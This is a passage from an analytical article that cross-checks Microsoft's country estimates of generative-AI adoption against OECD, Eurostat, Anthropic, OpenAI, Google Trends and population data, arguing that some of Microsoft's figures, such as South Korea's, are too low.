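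The OECD's estimates correlate at 0.78 with Microsoft's and 0.63 with Eurostat's. The OECD's average for the last quarter of 2025 is 27%, compared with Microsoft's 30%, but the OECD divides by the whole population, including children and retired people. It found that about 8% of people aged 65 and over use chatbots. If 65% of the population is aged 15 to 64, 18% is older, and no children under 15 use chatbots, the rate for ages 15 to 64 would be about 39%. That is 9 points above Microsoft's, even though the OECD leaves out apps. The real difference is smaller if Similarweb counts some people once per device.

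### Where people use Claude

On Anthropic's index of Claude use per working-age person, a value of 1 means that a country's share of use equals its share of the world's working-age people. Microsoft's estimates can be put on the same scale:

(country's share of AI users) ÷ (country's share of working-age people) = country's AI User Share ÷ world AI User Share

The table compares values from the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's index with Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025.

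| Country | Claude use, relative to the world | AI User Share, relative to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Canada | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| India | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | 0.58 (West African average) |

The order is similar except for India, but the differences between countries are much larger for Claude. One reason is that a programmer who works with Claude all day counts for more than someone who asks it one question. Another is that Claude attracts many programmers. Computer and mathematical jobs account for about 30% of Claude use but only 4% of American employment, according to the June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026). A country with many software developers will therefore rank higher for Claude than for AI in general.

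Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea led Anthropic's index in 2025, but Microsoft ranked Israel only 12th and South Korea 25th. Anthropic's January 2026 edition listed the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the leaders in total use. India ranks second in total use because of its large population, even though its use per person is far below average.

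Claude use also seems to be getting more concentrated. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% in November 2025, according to Anthropic data reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site.

### Where people use ChatGPT

OpenAI ranks countries by the number of ChatGPT messages per person. The newest data, in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), run to September 2026 and cover free and paid individual accounts, but not company accounts or the coding tool Codex. According to OpenAI's launch report for the series (2026), they also exclude people who gave an age under 18 and people who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations. OpenAI adds random noise to protect privacy and leaves out countries where it does not operate.

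OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) lists Singapore and the Netherlands among the countries where the largest share of people use ChatGPT. The United States and India have the most users.

Microsoft reports a widening divide, while OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) has a section headed "The adoption gap is closing". OpenAI's evidence there is that countries such as Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose in its ranking during the second quarter of 2026. But a country can rise in a ranking while falling further behind the leaders. Suppose messages per person rise from 10 to 14 in the leading country and from 2 to 3 in a lower-ranked one. The lower-ranked country would overtake any country that stayed at 2.5, even though its gap with the leader grew from 8 messages to 11.

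Growth rates give OpenAI's claim more support. Since July 2023, the number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). As in Microsoft's data, though, these places can have faster relative growth and still fall further behind in percentage points.

A ranking by messages also depends on how many messages each user sends. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) ranked Austria 11th, Japan 35th and Brazil 42nd in the first quarter of 2026. Japan could rank below Austria because a smaller share of people there use ChatGPT or because each user sends fewer messages.

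OpenAI has also given user numbers for a few countries, which allow a more direct check. The second column of figures below shows Microsoft's shares for the second half of 2025 multiplied by each country's approximate working-age population. Kun.uz (2026) lists most of these shares.

| Country | ChatGPT users reported by OpenAI | Users of all tracked services, from Microsoft's estimate |
|---|---|---|
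| South Korea | Over 25 million a month | 11 million |
| United Kingdom | Over 20 million (period not given) | 17 million |
| India | 100 million a week | 155 million |
| UAE | Over 3.5 million (period not given) | Just under 6 million |
| Ireland | Over 1 million a week | 1.6 million |

The Indian figure comes from a newspaper column by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which TechRepublic reported in *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*.

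Microsoft's estimate for South Korea is almost certainly much too low. It covers 19 services, including ChatGPT, yet it is less than half of OpenAI's count of 25 million for ChatGPT alone. Some of those 25 million are probably second accounts, children or people over 64, but these groups would have to make up more than half of the total to close the gap. Even Microsoft's 40.6% for the second quarter of 2026 comes to fewer than 15 million people.

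Microsoft's and OpenAI's figures for India and Ireland are compatible, because more people use at least one AI service in a month than use ChatGPT in a week. For Microsoft's UAE estimate to be right, about 40% of the country's AI users would have to be missing from OpenAI's count. They could use only other chatbots, or OpenAI's figure of "more than 3.5 million" could be out of date. Still, OpenAI's count and the low web traffic together give some reason to doubt that the UAE is as far ahead as Microsoft's ranking suggests.

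### Google searches for "ChatGPT"

Misra and colleagues made their own comparison with outside data, using Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each country. They wrote that interest in "ChatGPT" was exceptionally high in five countries, and that this "strengthens the credibility" of their measure. Their own estimates for those countries vary widely:

| Country | AI User Share | AI users among people who are online |
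|---|---|---|
| Panama | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Peru | 13.4% | 16.2% |
| Nepal | 12.3% | 21.6% |
| Pakistan | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| Sri Lanka | 6.2% | 12.0% |

In Pakistan and Panama, the rate among people who are online is clearly higher than the paper's 20% average for most other countries. It is similar in Nepal and lower in Peru and Sri Lanka. Microsoft's estimate for Sri Lanka is probably far too low if searches are a good sign of use. Otherwise, search data can't be used to support the estimates for the other four countries either.

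The data come from Google Trends, which shows a term's share of all searches in a country, so ChatGPT can rank high where people make few other searches. Regular users may also stop searching for ChatGPT once they have the app or a bookmark, while new users still search for it by name.

The paper's reference links to Google Trends results for "chatgp", without the final "t", over one day. The typo may be only in the link, but one day is far too short to compare with telemetry collected over months. The window also moves, so anyone who follows the link sees a different day from the one Misra and colleagues saw.

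A proper test would compare searches with AI User Share in every country over the same months. Five countries picked for high search interest cannot show whether the two measures agree, because countries with low interest might have equally high AI use.

### Testing the world total

The world had 8.28 billion people in April 2026, according to United Nations data cited by We Are Social (2026), and about 5.3 billion of them were aged 15 to 64. Multiplying that number by Microsoft's world share gives a total to compare with ChatGPT's weekly users:

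| Period | World AI User Share | Implied AI users | ChatGPT's weekly users | ChatGPT's users as a share of the implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 800 million | 500 million (March 2025) | 62% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 860 million | Over 800 million (January 2026) | 93% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 940 million | Over 900 million (February 2026) | 95% |
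| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 1 billion | Over 1 billion (August 2026) | 100% |

The figures for March 2025 and February 2026 come from Search Engine Land, and the one for January 2026 from OpenAI. In August, OpenAI wrote that more than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT but did not say over what period. *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a guide by the marketing company Superlines, calls them weekly users.

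The number of weekly ChatGPT users should be well below Microsoft's total, because Microsoft also counts people who use ChatGPT less than once a week, people who use only other services, and visitors who never send a message. In its regional data, OpenAI counts someone as active only if they sent a message in the past seven days.

The mismatch is larger when China is excluded. Microsoft's total for early 2026 includes about 160 million people in China, few of whom use ChatGPT. That leaves about 780 million AI users in the rest of the world, compared with over 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone.

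Duplicate accounts could explain part of this. Someone with one account for work and another for private use may count twice in OpenAI's total. Users outside ages 15 to 64 could explain another part, since Microsoft's total leaves them out. Weekly counting has the opposite effect, because it misses occasional users.

To see how these corrections combine, suppose that 10% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly accounts are duplicates and 10% of the remaining people are under 15 or over 64. That leaves 729 million people. If three-quarters of monthly users are active in a given week, 972 million people of working age use ChatGPT in a month. Adding Microsoft's figure of 160 million users in China gives about 1.13 billion, or 21% of the world's working-age people, compared with Microsoft's 17.8%. For the total to match Microsoft's 940 million, about 27% of the accounts would have to be duplicates, even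 if every chatbot user outside China used ChatGPT.

Microsoft's estimate of the share of people worldwide who use generative AI is therefore probably too low, though perhaps by only a few percentage points outside China. Counting all of China's users would raise the estimate further.

The trends also differ. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled between March 2025 and August 2026, while Microsoft's share rose by 25% between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. More frequent use accounts for some of this difference, since a person who goes from monthly to weekly use adds to OpenAI's count but not to Microsoft's. Liu and colleagues found that visits per ChatGPT user rose by 50% in the year to April 2025. But if the proportion of monthly users who are active each week had risen from 60% to 80%, that alone would have increased weekly users by only a third, and the number of monthly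 users would still have had to grow by half for weekly users to double.

Microsoft's November 2025 total of more than 1.2 billion people who had ever used AI tools is, as expected, larger than the 860 million current users implied by the 16.3% figure. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that about 70% of people who had ever tried AI were still using it in late 2025.

However, the 1.2 billion figure is itself hard to reconcile with other counts. China's official survey found 515 million users there in June 2025, and ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by January 2026, nearly all of them presumably outside China. Together these exceed 1.3 billion, without counting people who had tried AI and stopped or who used only another chatbot such as Gemini. The figure was probably a considerable underestimate, though "more than 1.2 billion" may be literally true.

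### What agreement between the sources would show

Singapore ranks at or near the top in all of these sources. Because they use different data and divide by different populations, its high position is unlikely to be a product of Microsoft's formula. No other source ranks the UAE first, although it is not among the OECD's 37 countries.

The correlation of 0.78 between the OECD's figures and Microsoft's does not show that the percentages are right, because halving every country's estimate would leave it unchanged. Much of the correlation may also come from income, since any two measures that are high in rich countries and low in poor ones will be correlated, even if both are wrong about which rich countries lead. Comparing countries with similar incomes is a harder test, and Microsoft's estimates do less well on it. Microsoft put the Netherlands almost 10 points ahead of Denmark in the first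 half of 2025, while Liu and colleagues found nearly the same rate of ChatGPT use in both, and Eurostat found more AI use in Denmark.

Microsoft, Semrush and Similarweb also all depend heavily on visits to chatbot websites, so they tend to miss AI use inside office software and search engines, and much of the use on phones. If a country's people mostly use AI in those ways, all three sources will underestimate adoption there, and their agreement will make the low estimates look accurate. This may be one reason the OECD's estimates match Microsoft's better than they match Eurostat's survey, in which people could report any kind of use.

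OpenAI's user counts are the most independent check, because they include its app and don't require an estimate of how many people own computers. They cover only one company's product, so they cannot give a country's total number of AI users, but they set a minimum for it once duplicates and people outside the age range are removed. If OpenAI published monthly users by country and age group, researchers could count how many of Microsoft's estimates fall below that minimum, as South Korea's appears to.
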